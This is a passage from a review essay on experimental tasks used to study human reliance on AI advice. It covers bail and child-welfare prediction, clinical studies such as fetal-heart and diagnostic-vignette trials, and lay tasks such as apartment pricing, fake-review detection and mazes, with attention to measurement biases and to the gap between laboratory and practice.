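This becomes a bias if the police are more likely to catch some people than others. Suppose that 40% of defendants in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, but the police arrest three quarters of the offenders in the first and half in the second. The arrest rates will be 30% and 20%. A participant who correctly believes that defendants from both neighbourhoods are equally likely to reoffend will score worse than one who thinks those from the first are more likely to. An AI system trained on the same records will share the error, and researchers will count agreement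 with it as appropriate reliance. Missed court dates avoid this problem because courts record them directly.

The selective labels problem affects the datasets too. Green and Chen started with records on 151,461 defendants and kept 47,141, partly because they could use only people who had been free before trial. The defendants whom judges considered most dangerous are mostly missing, so the experiment can't show how people would judge them.

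Other critics object to treating the task as a benchmark at all, however accurate the risk scores are. Researchers who ask only whether a person or a model predicts the recorded outcome assume that courts should make these predictions and that detention is a suitable response. Green (2020), in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, argues that work on algorithmic fairness considers too narrow a range of questions about justice, and that even "fair" algorithms can reinforce discrimination.

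The task still has advantages. Its outcomes are events that happened to real people, so researchers don't need a panel to decide the right answer. They can also use the known outcomes to design experiments. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) did this in one version of its experiment, showing crowd workers the algorithm's estimate only when it was more accurate than their own. This ideal version could then be compared with one in which the algorithm had to predict when its advice would help.

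Courts also use these tools on a large scale. According to Dartmouth, COMPAS had assessed more than a million offenders by 2018. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed its use in sentencing but told courts to exercise discretion in assessing an individual's score. This safeguard works only if judges can tell when a score is wrong. Green and Chen found that crowd workers couldn't do this reliably, which is a good reason to test judges. But judges may perform differently, so the laboratory task is better suited to finding possible problems with risk scores than to estimating their effects in court.

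### Child welfare screening

The other main civic task is screening reports of suspected child abuse. Lai and colleagues list one study of this task, in which De-Arteaga and colleagues examined a model that helps hotline workers identify high-risk cases when they decide which reports should be investigated.

Child welfare screening decisions, like bail decisions, affect which outcomes researchers can observe later. Courts lack outcomes mainly for the defendants they detain, whereas child welfare agencies lack them mainly for the families they don't investigate. If a worker wrongly screens out a report, the mistake may never come to light unless someone calls again. An experiment that uses only investigated cases would therefore leave out many of the most important errors. One that uses later reports as its ground truth would depend on who gets reported, much as reoffending tasks depend on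 who gets arrested.

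## Healthcare tasks

Medical tasks range from judging a few symptoms on a screen to treating a real patient with an AI system's help. Tasks closer to practice include more of the doctor's job but give researchers less control over what the doctor sees and what the AI advises. The table starts with the type furthest from practice.

| Type of task | What participants see | Usual participants | Ground truth | What is missing |
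|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short profile | A few symptoms and facts | Nurses or doctors | A diagnosis written with the case, or a guideline | Most of what makes real patients hard to diagnose |
| Image or recording | One scan or trace, sometimes with a few facts | Specialists | A later test, or specialists' labels | The patient's history and the decision that follows |
| Written case | History, examination and test results | Doctors, sometimes the public | The real patient's diagnosis, or a panel's answer | The work of collecting the information |
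| Simulated consultation | A virtual patient who answers questions | Doctors | The diagnosis written into the case | Advanced tests and later visits |
| Live care | Real patients | Staff on duty | What happens to the patient | Control over the cases and the advice |

### Short profiles

The simplest medical task is the diagnosis task in the catalogue by Lai and colleagues, which has versions for COVID-19 and balance disorders. Researchers can write such cases quickly and change one fact at a time, but there may be little evidence that the answers are correct.

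For *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), researchers gave ChatGPT a medical textbook from 2010 and had it draft fictional patients, diagnoses and recommendations, some of them deliberately wrong. They checked the drafts against the textbook, and one physician approved the final versions. These cases are probably good enough for a study of trust in advice about common complaints, but they would be a poor test of diagnostic skill, because a patient invented to fit a diagnosis is likely to fit it better than a real patient would.

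Short patient profiles can also show how doctors weigh evidence. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, surveyed 372 Danish primary care physicians to see how they weigh signals from AI against established tools. The AEA RCT Registry's *AI adoption in primary care* appears to describe the same experiment. Physicians read about a patient, estimated the probability of disease and decided whether to prescribe an antibiotic, then saw a signal from an AI tool or another source. Because they stated a probability first, the researchers can detect when advice changes a physician's belief but not the prescription. The researchers check the prescriptions against Danish guidelines, so the study can show whether AI moves physicians towards recommended practice, but not whether patients would recover faster.

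### Images and recordings

Image tasks usually need specialists as participants. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, cite an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and both groups did worse than the AI alone.

The form of the advice may matter as much as its accuracy. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gave physicians advice from a language model, in different formats, on radiology cases. Physicians who saw the model's standard answer were 5.0 percentage points more accurate than those without advice (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 11.8), and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate (−4.0 to 9.0). Both intervals include zero, but the researchers report that format had a large effect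 overall. An experiment that tests only one format could therefore miss a benefit that another would show.

Doctors also read recordings, such as the cardiotocograph, which traces a baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions during labour. *Randomised study of human machine collaboration for cardiotocography interpretation during labour* (Ben M'Barek, Ben M'Barek and colleagues, 2026) recruited 211 obstetricians, midwives and trainee doctors in 23 countries to judge up to 100 recordings online. Participants saw the last 45 minutes before each birth, with the baby's sex, gestational age and birth weight. They predicted whether the baby's umbilical cord blood would have a pH below 7.15, a sign that the baby may have been short of oxygen. A random two thirds of each participant's cases came with an AI system's risk estimate and the reasons for it.

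The ground truth is a chemical measurement, so it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the trace. Participants were right in 54.0% of cases without the AI and 61.4% with it. With the AI, they detected 61.7% of the babies with low pH, up from 49.3%, and did not wrongly flag significantly more healthy babies.

The published figures also allow an estimate of the AI's own accuracy. When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If $h$ is the person's accuracy, $d$ the share of cases on which they disagree and $m$ the share of those on which the AI is right, then

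$$\text{AI accuracy} = h + d(2m - 1)$$

With the AI's help, participants disagreed with it in 31.6% of cases, and the AI was right in 66.6% of those. Their accuracy with help was therefore $61.4 + 31.6 \times 0.332$, or about 72%, compared with about 70% without help. The AI augmented the clinicians, but there was no synergy, because they would have done better by always accepting its answer. (The paper reports the disagreement rates of 31.6% and 41.0% for the wrong groups, since only swapping them produces its overall rate of 34.6%.)

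The participants also had information that staff in a labour ward lack, since staff cannot know during labour when the last 45 minutes have begun or weigh the baby before it is born. The researchers left out caesarean births because the gap between the end of the recording and the delivery was unknown. This exclusion probably removed many cases in which a worrying trace had led staff to act.

### Written cases

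A written case, or vignette, gives the participant a patient's history, examination findings and test results in about a page of text. This format suits language models, which can process the same text the participant reads.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases. All of them could use their usual references, and half could also use GPT-4. The cases came from real patients and had never been public, so the model could not have memorized them. The researchers avoided simple cases and extremely rare ones, and replaced phrases that would give the diagnosis away, such as the name of a distinctive rash, with plain descriptions.

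The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, and the adjusted difference of two points could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The score measured much more than whether the diagnosis was right. Participants listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps, and a blank box earned no points. A doctor with an hour for six cases may not fill every box, which a language model can do in seconds. The researchers had also refined their instructions to GPT-4 and gave it the full case, while doctors wrote their own questions. The gap between 92% and 76% therefore doesn't measure the difference in how often GPT-4 and the doctors found the right disease.

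A similar trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, reached a different result with a different kind of question. In it, 92 doctors decided how to manage five patients. These questions had "no clear right answers", so experts agreed on a scoring guide. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) reports that GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case. The two trials recruited through the same three institutions, used the same model and began within days of each other, so the task is a plausible reason for the different results. According to the review, differences in the available information, the scoring or how doctors used the model could also explain them.

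Prescribing antibiotics is another decision without an obvious correct answer. In *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (2025), 42 clinicians from 23 British hospitals read 12 cases of patients on intravenous antibiotics and decided whether each patient could switch to tablets. *AI support shifts antibiotic switching decisions* reports that the researchers defined a correct answer for each case and made some of the AI's recommendations wrong. Clinicians often kept their own decision when the AI was wrong, and many decisions were the same with or without it. Where the AI made a clear difference, clinicians became less likely to switch patients to tablets. They opened its explanations only 9% of the time.

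Clinicians may have been more willing to accept advice to keep the treatment unchanged because changing it feels riskier. If so, a single reliance rate would hide this difference, since it combines advice to change treatment with advice to keep it unchanged.

### Medical advice for the public

Bean and colleagues used written cases to study how people respond to a medical problem at home. Their 1,298 British participants each received up to two of ten scenarios, written as if the participant had the symptoms. Participants chose among five responses, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

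Three doctors revised the scenarios until they all agreed on the best response to each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. The language models did well at naming a condition when given the full text, but were much less successful once a person was involved.

| Stage | Share of cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the whole scenario | 94.9% on average |
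| Model talks with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant gives a final answer | Below 34.5% with every model |

Participants without a language model had 1.76 times the odds of correctly naming a condition, compared with participants who used one. The two groups did not differ significantly in choosing a response. Participants with a model chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time, while the models alone averaged 56.3%.

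Some of the loss came from what people told the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant began with only part of the necessary information. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Participants often missed even good suggestions, because the models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct, and the conditions participants chose were correct only slightly more often.

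Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on related questions from medical licensing exams while people using it scored below 20% on the scenario. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient, the simulated patients did better than real people, and their results varied far less. A study that leaves people out could therefore make a system look safer than it is.

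Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since. They expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether people using them would do better. A model that asks better questions might well recover some of the missing information. But the participants had an advantage over real patients, because a doctor had helped put their symptoms into words.

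### Simulated consultations

In a simulated consultation, participants must question the patient and decide which facts to record, work that someone has already done in a written case. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients. A language model played each patient from a script. It answered questions and gave the results of simple examinations, but refused requests for scans or laboratory tests.

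In a random selection of consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to try. The doctor then submitted up to three diagnoses. These included the correct diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The doctor's first diagnosis was also right more often with the assistant, but that difference could be due to chance.

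The assistant kept running during the other consultations, with its suggestions hidden from the doctor. Comparing the two conditions gives a much better estimate of overreliance than agreement alone. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% if they could not. Most of the agreement with wrong advice would probably have happened anyway, because some cases mislead both doctors and AI systems. The remaining 17 percentage points may be overreliance, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

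The gain in accuracy also calls for some caution. Doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, while the assistant drew on more than 1,000 clinical guidelines, so some of the benefit may come simply from having a reference source. The virtual patient and the assistant both used versions of GPT-4o, which may have made the patient's answers unusually easy for the assistant to interpret. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

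### Trials in live care

In studies of live care, researchers randomly assign patients or staff to groups with or without the AI and then track what happens. The largest test of computer help with fetal heart recordings, *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)* (Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues, 2017), took place in 24 maternity units in Britain and Ireland. Software analysed the recording during labour and showed blue, yellow or red alerts, in order of increasing severity, but did not recommend any action.

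Brocklehurst and colleagues analysed data from 46,042 women. Their main outcome, death or serious illness in the baby, occurred in 0.7% of births both with and without the software. They also found no difference in children's development at age two.

INFANT differs from the 2026 experiment in both its software and its question, so it doesn't show that the newer result is wrong. Ben M’Barek and colleagues attribute INFANT's result partly to its software's performance and to a lack of staff training. An expert who checked the last red alert in 473 recordings considered only 58% of these alerts valid, and in 27% the monitor had picked up the mother's heartbeat instead of the baby's.

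INFANT also gives reason to doubt that reading the trace better would be enough. A panel reviewed the care of 71 babies with poor outcomes and judged that different care would probably or possibly have helped 27 of them. In most of those 27 cases, staff had recognized the abnormal trace but failed to respond properly. An experiment that ends when the clinician classifies the recording can't detect this failure.

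Live trials don't always show smaller effects than laboratory ones. *Can we rely on artificial intelligence to guide antimicrobial therapy?* (2025) describes two randomized trials of computer prompts that appeared as hospital doctors ordered antibiotics. The prompts were part of a wider package of measures, which cut the days of treatment with extended-spectrum drugs by 28.4% for pneumonia and 17.4% for urinary infections, compared with the hospitals' usual efforts to limit antibiotics. The researchers found no significant difference in safety. By contrast, the British clinicians who read written cases changed few of their decisions. They faced a different choice, but advice may also influence doctors more when they are placing an order than when they are reading about a hypothetical patient.

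Other benefits are visible only in real work. *Artificial intelligence (AI) may reduce cognitive load for sonographers in fetal ultrasound* (Cheng and Shroff, 2025) summarizes a trial in which sonographers scanned pregnant women for signs of heart disease in the baby. AI-assisted scans were about as accurate as standard ones but took significantly less time, a benefit that a study measuring only accuracy would have missed.

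Such trials remain scarce for some decisions. *AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections* (2026) searched four databases and found ten eligible studies of AI advice on antibiotics for hospital patients. Doctors used the system in practice in only three of them. Researchers often test new tools on simulated patients first. For example, Waldock (2025), in *Improving Antimicrobial Prescribing Safety*, tested the prescribing assistant Ask Eolas on simulated cases with 60 clinicians from Britain's National Health Service.

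### What changes between the test and the clinic

Disease is usually far more common in a test set than in a clinic. Ben M'Barek and colleagues chose 50 recordings with low pH and 50 without, and acknowledge that they raised the rate artificially to make the statistics more reliable. In the database they drew from, 19% of babies had low pH. In INFANT, 11.5% of babies with a recorded measurement did, and the rate among all babies may have been lower if staff were more likely to test those they were worried about.

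The next table applies the participants' detection and false-alarm rates from the experiment to 1,000 births at each rate of low pH.

| | Half have low pH, no AI | Half have low pH, with AI | 11.5% have low pH, no AI | 11.5% have low pH, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies with low pH | 500 | 500 | 115 | 115 |
| Correctly flagged | 247 | 309 | 57 | 71 |
| Healthy babies wrongly flagged | 207 | 194 | 366 | 343 |
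| Share of alarms that are right | 54% | 61% | 13% | 17% |
| Overall accuracy | 54% | 61% | 58% | 61% |

At the lower rate, the AI adds about four percentage points to accuracy instead of about seven, and roughly five out of six alarms are false. As in predicting violent crime, always answering "no" would be more accurate, at 88.5%, but it would miss every baby in danger.

The calculation assumes that clinicians would behave the same at both rates, which is unlikely. Participants learned the answer after every case, and each batch of ten recordings contained exactly five with low pH. They could easily have noticed that about half the babies were affected and flagged more babies than they would on a ward. Clinicians used to seeing healthy babies would probably raise fewer false alarms but miss more babies with low pH.

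Researchers also make test sets harder through the cases they select. Goh and colleagues avoided cases with few plausible diagnoses, and Cusacovich and colleagues chose 40 difficult cases. Difficult cases leave more room for AI to help, so the improvement measured on them may overstate the benefit for a typical mix of patients. Cusacovich and colleagues describe their study as a stress test for this reason.

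Test cases also leave out most of the patient's history and follow-up. A family doctor may know how a patient usually describes pain, and can ask them to return in two days if the diagnosis is unclear. Waiting is often a sensible way to learn more, but most experiments require an immediate answer. Goh and colleagues note that their cases lacked the clinical context that good decisions depend on.

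Studies usually leave out time pressure or impose a different kind from what doctors face at work. Participants in the 2026 fetal heart experiment could log out and continue another day. Goh and colleagues set a time limit, but their doctors had no other patients waiting. Imperial College London's *Understanding antimicrobial resistance* explains that hospital doctors often have to decide quickly with incomplete information, and that the organization of their work affects how they apply guidance. Time pressure could make doctors accept AI advice without checking it or ignore it altogether, so it is hard to predict whether studies without realistic pressure overestimate or underestimate how much doctors rely on AI.

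Short experiments also miss the effects of long use. Wang and Baiocchi separate the immediate effect of AI advice, when a doctor receives it for the first time, from the habituation effect, which is the further change after they have received it on every earlier case. If $\delta$ is the immediate effect and $\Delta$ the habituation effect, the overall effect is

$$\tau = \delta + \Delta$$

Suppose that alerts at first raise the share of correct decisions by five percentage points, but the gain shrinks to one point over a year of hospital use as doctors grow tired of them. A study with six cases per doctor would measure a gain close to five points and miss the decline.

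### Is reliance the right thing to measure?

In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers depend too much on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance when they evaluate AI for clinicians. These measures assume that the AI and the clinician answer the same question and that the clinician either accepts or rejects the AI's answer. Sivaraman and colleagues think this is often a poor description of medicine, and they include their own earlier work in the criticism.

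Doctors may use part of a recommendation, or take an idea from it and reach a different conclusion. In an earlier study by Sivaraman's group, intensive care clinicians chose which parts of the AI's treatment advice to follow based on how urgent the case was. Some systems make no recommendation to accept or reject. Lai and colleagues describe one that finds similar images for pathologists diagnosing prostate cancer. A pathologist can use it to test a suspicion, but the usual definition of reliance doesn't apply.

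The AI's role can also change between the experiment and the hospital. A participant may take a recommendation seriously when it appears beside the case, but on a ward the same recommendation is useless if it arrives after the doctor has placed the order. Doctors may also use the AI in ways its designers didn't plan, such as to show an explanation to a patient or justify a decision to a colleague.

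Their most serious objection is that the question the AI answers may be only a small part of what the doctor is trying to do. Suppose a doctor suspects a strained muscle, and the AI wrongly suggests a blood clot in the lung. The doctor orders a scan, which shows no clot but reveals pneumonia. An experiment that asked for a diagnosis before the scan could record this as overreliance, even though the wrong advice helped the patient.

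That can happen, but researchers would have to show that it happens often enough to justify the extra tests. In the INFANT trial, staff took fetal blood samples from 10.3% of women monitored with the software and 9.5% of those monitored without it, and babies did no better with it. Wrong advice can also lead to scans that find nothing and delay the right treatment.

Reliance is also hard to define when the right answer is unsettled. The study of antibiotic switching describes the "frequent absence of a ground truth" as one source of complexity in treating infections, but its researchers had to define an answer for each case to determine which advice was wrong. Bean and colleagues solved this problem by rewriting their scenarios until the doctors agreed. This makes scoring fair but removes the disputed cases, where a second opinion might be most useful.

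Sivaraman and colleagues would keep reliance measures, but they suggest placing the AI in a more realistic workflow and measuring what the clinician is trying to achieve. A radiologist, for example, could write a normal report instead of accepting or rejecting a diagnosis. The Danish experiment on antibiotics partly does this, because doctors can order a laboratory test.

Simple controlled tasks can isolate causes, which is the best argument for using them. INFANT showed that the software didn't improve outcomes, but its main comparison couldn't show whether the alerts were wrong, staff ignored them or staff responded badly. Investigating this required a separate review of individual cases. The package tested in the antibiotic trials worked, but comparing it with usual practice can't show how much of the benefit came from the prompts.

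Controlled tasks also let researchers test dangerous advice, which no hospital could responsibly do on patients. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which 572 clinicians judged the causes of breathing failure from written cases with chest X-rays. Some received advice from a deliberately biased AI, and their accuracy fell. Serious harm is also so rare that live trials need very large numbers of participants. INFANT recruited for more than three years, while Goh and colleagues tested 50 doctors in a month.

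Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that would give live trials more of this control. Some doctors have the AI throughout, some never have it, and others gain or lose it at staggered times. This lets researchers separate the AI's immediate effect from the effect of doctors getting used to it, and check whether doctors who lose the AI perform worse than those who never had it. The design is meant for systems that give a single recommendation and don't change during the trial, so researchers would have to adapt it for a chatbot that a doctor questions freely.

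## Everyday, artificial and stand-in tasks for lay participants

Everyday and invented tasks let researchers recruit hundreds of lay participants and control things that a hospital or a court would otherwise decide.

| Task | What researchers can control | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Apartment prices | Where the AI goes wrong, because they can read its formula and find cases that mislead it | An invented apartment has no true price |
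| Fake hotel reviews | The right answers, because they can pay people to write the fakes | People have almost no skill of their own to add |
| Fat content of meals | Which photos a simulated AI misreads, and when | A real system may make different mistakes |
| Mazes | Difficulty, the number of possible answers, and how easy an explanation is to check | Few people need an AI system to solve a maze |
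| Exam questions | The wording of the advice, with an answer key already available | People normally sit exams without help |
| Invented worlds | What participants know before they start | Real decision-makers bring knowledge with them |

### Apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works, as many designers of AI systems assume. The study used apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Participants saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway, and a price predicted by a simple formula. The formula added $1,000 for every square foot and $350,000 for every bathroom.

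Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The researchers also varied whether the formula used just those two facts or all eight, but they matched the two versions so that their predictions were almost always the same. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the formula.

Participants first practised on ten apartments and learned the true prices. In each trial of the main test, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The last apartment was designed to make the model's prediction too high. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added the full $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers invented this apartment because they could not find a suitable one in their data.

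People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than other participants did on ordinary apartments, where copying the model would have improved participants' estimates on average. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the formula stayed closer to its inflated price than people who couldn't. Three further experiments tested why.

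| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers changed | Did seeing the formula make the error harder to correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Divided prices by ten, to resemble typical American ones | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | Collected participants' own estimates before introducing the model | No clear difference |
| 4, without warning | 397 | Stopped asking participants to guess the model's prediction | Yes |
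| 4, with warning | 403 | Also pointed out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms | No clear difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, meaning that participants who were busy with the formula's numbers overlooked the odd apartment. The warning drew their attention back to it, and making their own estimate first may have done the same. Another possible cause is that people who knew the formula guessed that the model's prediction would be high, and in the first two experiments participants could still see their guess when they set their own price. This can't be the whole explanation, because the effect returned in the last experiment, where participants made no such guess.

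The evidence on mistakes comes from very few apartments, most of them invented. The invented apartments have no true price, so a lower estimate counts as better only because the formula's price was implausible. One real apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, provides a partial check. In both experiments that compared estimates of its price with its sale price, people who saw the formula made larger errors than people who had the model but didn't see the formula, and people with no model did best.

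The warning would also be harder to provide in practice. The researchers knew which apartments were unusual because they had chosen them for that reason, but a working system would have to detect such cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training another model to do this.

### Fake hotel reviews

Most people have some idea of what makes a home expensive, but they are bad at spotting fake reviews. Lai and Tan (2018) chose fake-review detection for *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* partly because it is hard for people. They also wanted a task that a machine could do well and that society would not want to automate fully.

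The study used 800 TripAdvisor reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 fakes that crowd workers had written for an earlier study. A simple model was trained on 80% of the reviews, and the other 320 were kept for the experiment. After seeing three practice examples, each participant judged 20 of these as real or fake and earned a small bonus for each right answer. Each version of the experiment had 80 participants.

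| Help with each review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| The AI's answer | 61.9% |
| The AI's answer and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The AI's answer, with the most influential words highlighted | 72.5% |
| The AI's answer and a statement that it is right about 87% of the time | 74.6% |
| *The AI alone* | *87.0%* |

Highlighting words without giving the AI's answer helped only slightly, and the benefit may have come from the practice examples. One participant noticed many highlighted uses of "my" in a fake practice review and looked for the same pattern afterwards.

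It is tempting to read the table as evidence that explanations helped people judge the AI's answers. But in this task, accuracy rises almost automatically when people agree with the AI more often. Suppose that participants can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and agree with it on a share $t$ of the reviews. If $a$ is the AI's accuracy, theirs will be

$$a\,t + (1-a)(1-t) = (1-a) + (2a-1)\,t$$

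With $a = 0.87$, this is $0.13 + 0.74\,t$. Each extra ten percentage points of agreement adds 7.4 points of accuracy, even if participants' judgment hasn't improved.

In the published results, participants shown highlighted words agreed with the AI on 78.7% of reviews and were right on 72.5%. Since the AI was 87% accurate, these figures imply that they rejected about 26% of its wrong answers and about 21% of its right ones, a ratio of about 1.3. To beat an AI this accurate, they would have had to reject wrong answers at nearly seven times the rate of right ones.

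Agreement also increased for poor reasons. When Lai and Tan highlighted words at random, participants agreed with the AI more than when they saw only its answer. Telling participants that the AI was right about 50% of the time, the same as a coin toss, even improved their performance compared with telling them nothing about its accuracy. This effect largely disappeared when the researchers added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times".

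Lai and Tan call the task a sandbox and warn against expecting 87% accuracy on deception in general. Someone could copy a genuine review word for word, for example, and readers could not detect this from the text alone. The fake reviews were also written by crowd workers for a study, and people who write them for a living may leave different clues.

### Mazes

By 2023, several experiments had found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that the tasks were partly responsible. A participant can solve the problem alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked. Accepting takes no effort but risks a mistake. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than solving. When people estimate the calories in a meal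 from a photo, adding up an AI's list of ingredients is about as much work as judging the photo themselves, so they have little reason to use the list.

To test this, the researchers needed a task whose difficulty they could adjust without changing anything else. They used mazes, which they could make harder by adding squares. Participants had to find which of four possible exits the starting point led to. Having four answers also made overreliance easier to detect, because someone guessing at random would match a wrong answer from the AI only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time on a yes-or-no question.

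The mazes measured 10, 25 or 50 squares per side. Six crowd workers tried them in advance, and the researchers dropped any small maze that someone got wrong and any larger one that everyone got right. The researchers set a simulated AI's accuracy at 80%, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Half of the 340 participants in the main experiment saw only the AI's chosen exit. The others also saw its route as a coloured line, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

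Without the coloured line, overreliance was higher in medium mazes than in small ones. The line made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in large ones, as the theory predicts. The experiment doesn't show at what maze size the line starts to help. The estimated effect in medium mazes was in the same direction as in large ones, but its margin of error included both no effect and a substantial one. Different people did the large mazes, and they did half as many, so the sizes are also harder to compare.

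A follow-up study provides stronger evidence because it changed how much effort checking took without changing the information. Participants received the AI's route as written directions ("left, up, right") that they had to trace themselves. Overreliance was higher than with the coloured line and no different than with no explanation. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. Paying participants more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

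Vasconcelos and colleagues then measured how much people valued an explanation. Participants chose between earning 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's answer and earning fewer credits for doing it with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice to find where a participant valued the two options equally. People gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a coloured line than for written directions.

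Showing more of the AI's reasoning helped in the maze task but did harm in the apartment task, and the effort of checking may explain the difference. In the maze task, anyone who looks can see the mistake, because the line goes through a wall. In the apartment task, the pricing formula shows how the model reached its price, but the participant still has to notice that three bathrooms are unusual and work out why the formula can't handle them.

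Almost any result can fit that account if researchers judge how much effort the task and its explanations required only after seeing the results. For example, Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations did not help in an earlier study because its review-reading task was too easy and the explanations for its law school questions were too hard to follow. Measuring effort beforehand, perhaps with the credit method, would make the account easier to prove wrong.

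### Invented worlds and exam questions

Mazes require no special knowledge, but some people may still be better at them than others. Tasks set in invented worlds make everyone a beginner. In studies catalogued by Lai and colleagues, participants choose medicines for aliens with made-up symptoms or recommend meals that suit the aliens' tastes. If the patients were human, some participants might follow an AI's advice because of its explanation and others because they already knew the treatment. Using alien patients lets researchers rule out prior knowledge.

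That also removes what a person might contribute. Chen and colleagues' proof, described earlier, implies that people can't outperform an AI in a discovery task unless they have some relevant knowledge. An alien clinic task is therefore well suited to studying whether people can follow a list of rules, but poorly suited to looking for human-AI synergy, unless researchers teach participants something the AI doesn't know.

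Participants can use their own reading and reasoning on exam questions, which gives them a real chance of catching an AI's mistake. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that reading an AI's written argument can take about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question. A finding that explanations don't help with exam questions may therefore be weak evidence about explanations that are quick to check.

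### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim divided evaluations of explanations into three levels, according to who takes part and what they do.

| Level | Participants | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts or other intended users | The real task | Radiologists write reports with an AI system's help |
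| Human-grounded | Lay people | A simplified task | Crowd workers judge a short list of symptoms |
| Functionally grounded | None | A calculation stands in for human judgment | Researchers count the rules in a model, assuming that shorter lists are easier to understand |

Experiments with lay participants are more demanding than most research on explanations. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that only about 20% of evaluations involve people.

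Studies with lay participants don't always belong on the middle level. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) treats its nutrition task as application-grounded because ordinary people are the intended users of a system that judges the fat in a meal. The same reasoning could apply to a system that estimates house prices for home buyers, though a home buyer has much more to lose than a crowd worker.

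### Proxy tasks

In a proxy task, participants predict what the AI will say instead of making the decision themselves. (Doshi-Velez and Kim use "proxy" differently, for the calculations at their lowest level of evaluation.) Researchers use proxy tasks to test whether people understand a model, and Rong and colleagues list them among the objective measures of understanding. Sometimes predicting the model is the practical goal, for example when field workers have to apply a decision rule.

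People who can predict a model may not make better decisions with it. In the apartment experiments, the proxy task was guessing what price the model would predict, and the people who were best at it made no better estimates of their own.

Buçinca and colleagues tested the assumption by using the same nutrition setting for a proxy task and an actual decision. Both versions used 24 photos of meals and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The AI classified meals by whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. Participants who received explanations saw example-based ones for half of the photos and ingredient-based ones for the other half. Example-based explanations showed four other meals that the AI classed as similar. Ingredient-based explanations listed the main ingredients that the AI had identified, which were sometimes wrong (e.g. avocados and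 bacon instead of apples and beets).

In the proxy task, 183 participants learned the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. In the actual task, 102 participants judged the meals themselves, without knowing the fat content. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw only the recommendations and 18 had no AI.

| | Proxy task: examples | Proxy task: ingredients | Actual task: examples | Actual task: ingredients |
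|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
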